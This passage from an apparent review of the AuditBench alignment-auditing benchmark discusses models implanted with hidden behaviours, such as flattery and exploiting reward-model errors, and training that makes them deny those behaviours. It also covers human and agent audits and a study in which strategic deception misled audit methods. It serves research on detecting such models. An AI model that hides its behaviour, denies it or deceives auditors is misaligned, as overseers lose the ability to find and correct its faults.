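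Steering with the first set of questions might increase praise in general, and the auditor would then call the trait steerable. That label would omit the most important fact, that the model already praises one group of users without steering. An auditor who knows the trigger should report it separately.

The classes also leave out whether a model denies its behaviour. Training against confession increased denial without removing the behaviours. A model that flatters users is in the same class whether it admits or denies doing so, because the class depends only on how strongly its responses express flattery. The difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on what the model says about itself.

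A model that denies a behaviour isn't necessarily lying. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, argues that a lie detector must be tested on a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and that existing trained models often fail this requirement. The accompanying post of the same name surveys seven families of model organisms and reports that, for most of them, there was only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model may instead have learned to deny a behaviour as a reflex. An audit report should therefore say that a model "denies the behaviour" and avoid "conceals" unless there is evidence that the model knows the denial is false.

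### Human teams and a hidden objective

In Marks and colleagues' 2025 human auditing game, teams of researchers investigated the model with 52 hidden biases. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective behind the biases, which was to exploit errors in reward models. Finding the biases was slow, and Kocher and colleagues note that not all teams succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

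The human teams' success rate of three out of four is higher than the investigator's 35.5% with chat alone, but four teams and one model are too few for a fair comparison. If the teams were a random sample, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The tasks also differed, since the investigator has to describe a single behaviour in each AuditBench model, while the human teams had to discover what many odd behaviours had in common.

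Finding that common purpose may be the more important skill. An auditor who knows that a model adds chocolate to recipes can correct that habit. If the auditor also knows that the model does this to get high ratings from a faulty reward model, they can look for other behaviours with the same cause and fix the training. AuditBench doesn't test this kind of reasoning, so a high score on it is weak evidence that an agent could replace the human teams.

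Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built agents to do the same job, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one of them uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours. Only agents make it practical to compare 13 set-ups on 56 models. A sensible compromise would be to compare tools using agents, then give the best ones to human teams for a few difficult models.

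### Limits of the benchmark

The success rates don't reflect false alarms, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. In a real audit, somebody would have to check all ten guesses, and the model might have no hidden behaviour. The investigator could also guess some behaviours without evidence. "Flattery", for example, is an obvious guess for almost any assistant. Running the investigator on the original Llama model would show how often the investigator guesses each of the 14 behaviours when there is no evidence for them.

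Publishing the benchmark makes this problem worse over time. An investigator with a list of the 14 behaviours could guess ten at random and succeed in 71% of runs without examining the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't receive the list, but later models may learn it from their training data. Researchers who use AuditBench with newer investigators should add unpublished behaviours.

The models may also have faults that their developers didn't intend. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, a user's message had replaced the assistant's response. As a result, some models added an invented user reply to their answers, which happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The success rate for chat alone fell only from about 37% to 35.5%, and scaffolded black-box tools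 remained the best, so the main findings don't seem to depend on the error. The corrected models still sometimes wander off topic or invent facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4.

The main results all come from one underlying model. The researchers implanted each behaviour with narrow training, so, as with other model organisms, it may differ from behaviours that arise naturally. The training against confession taught the models only to avoid admitting a behaviour, whereas *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that strategic deception could mislead both black-box and white-box audit methods. AuditBench is therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how often an audit of a commercial model would succeed.
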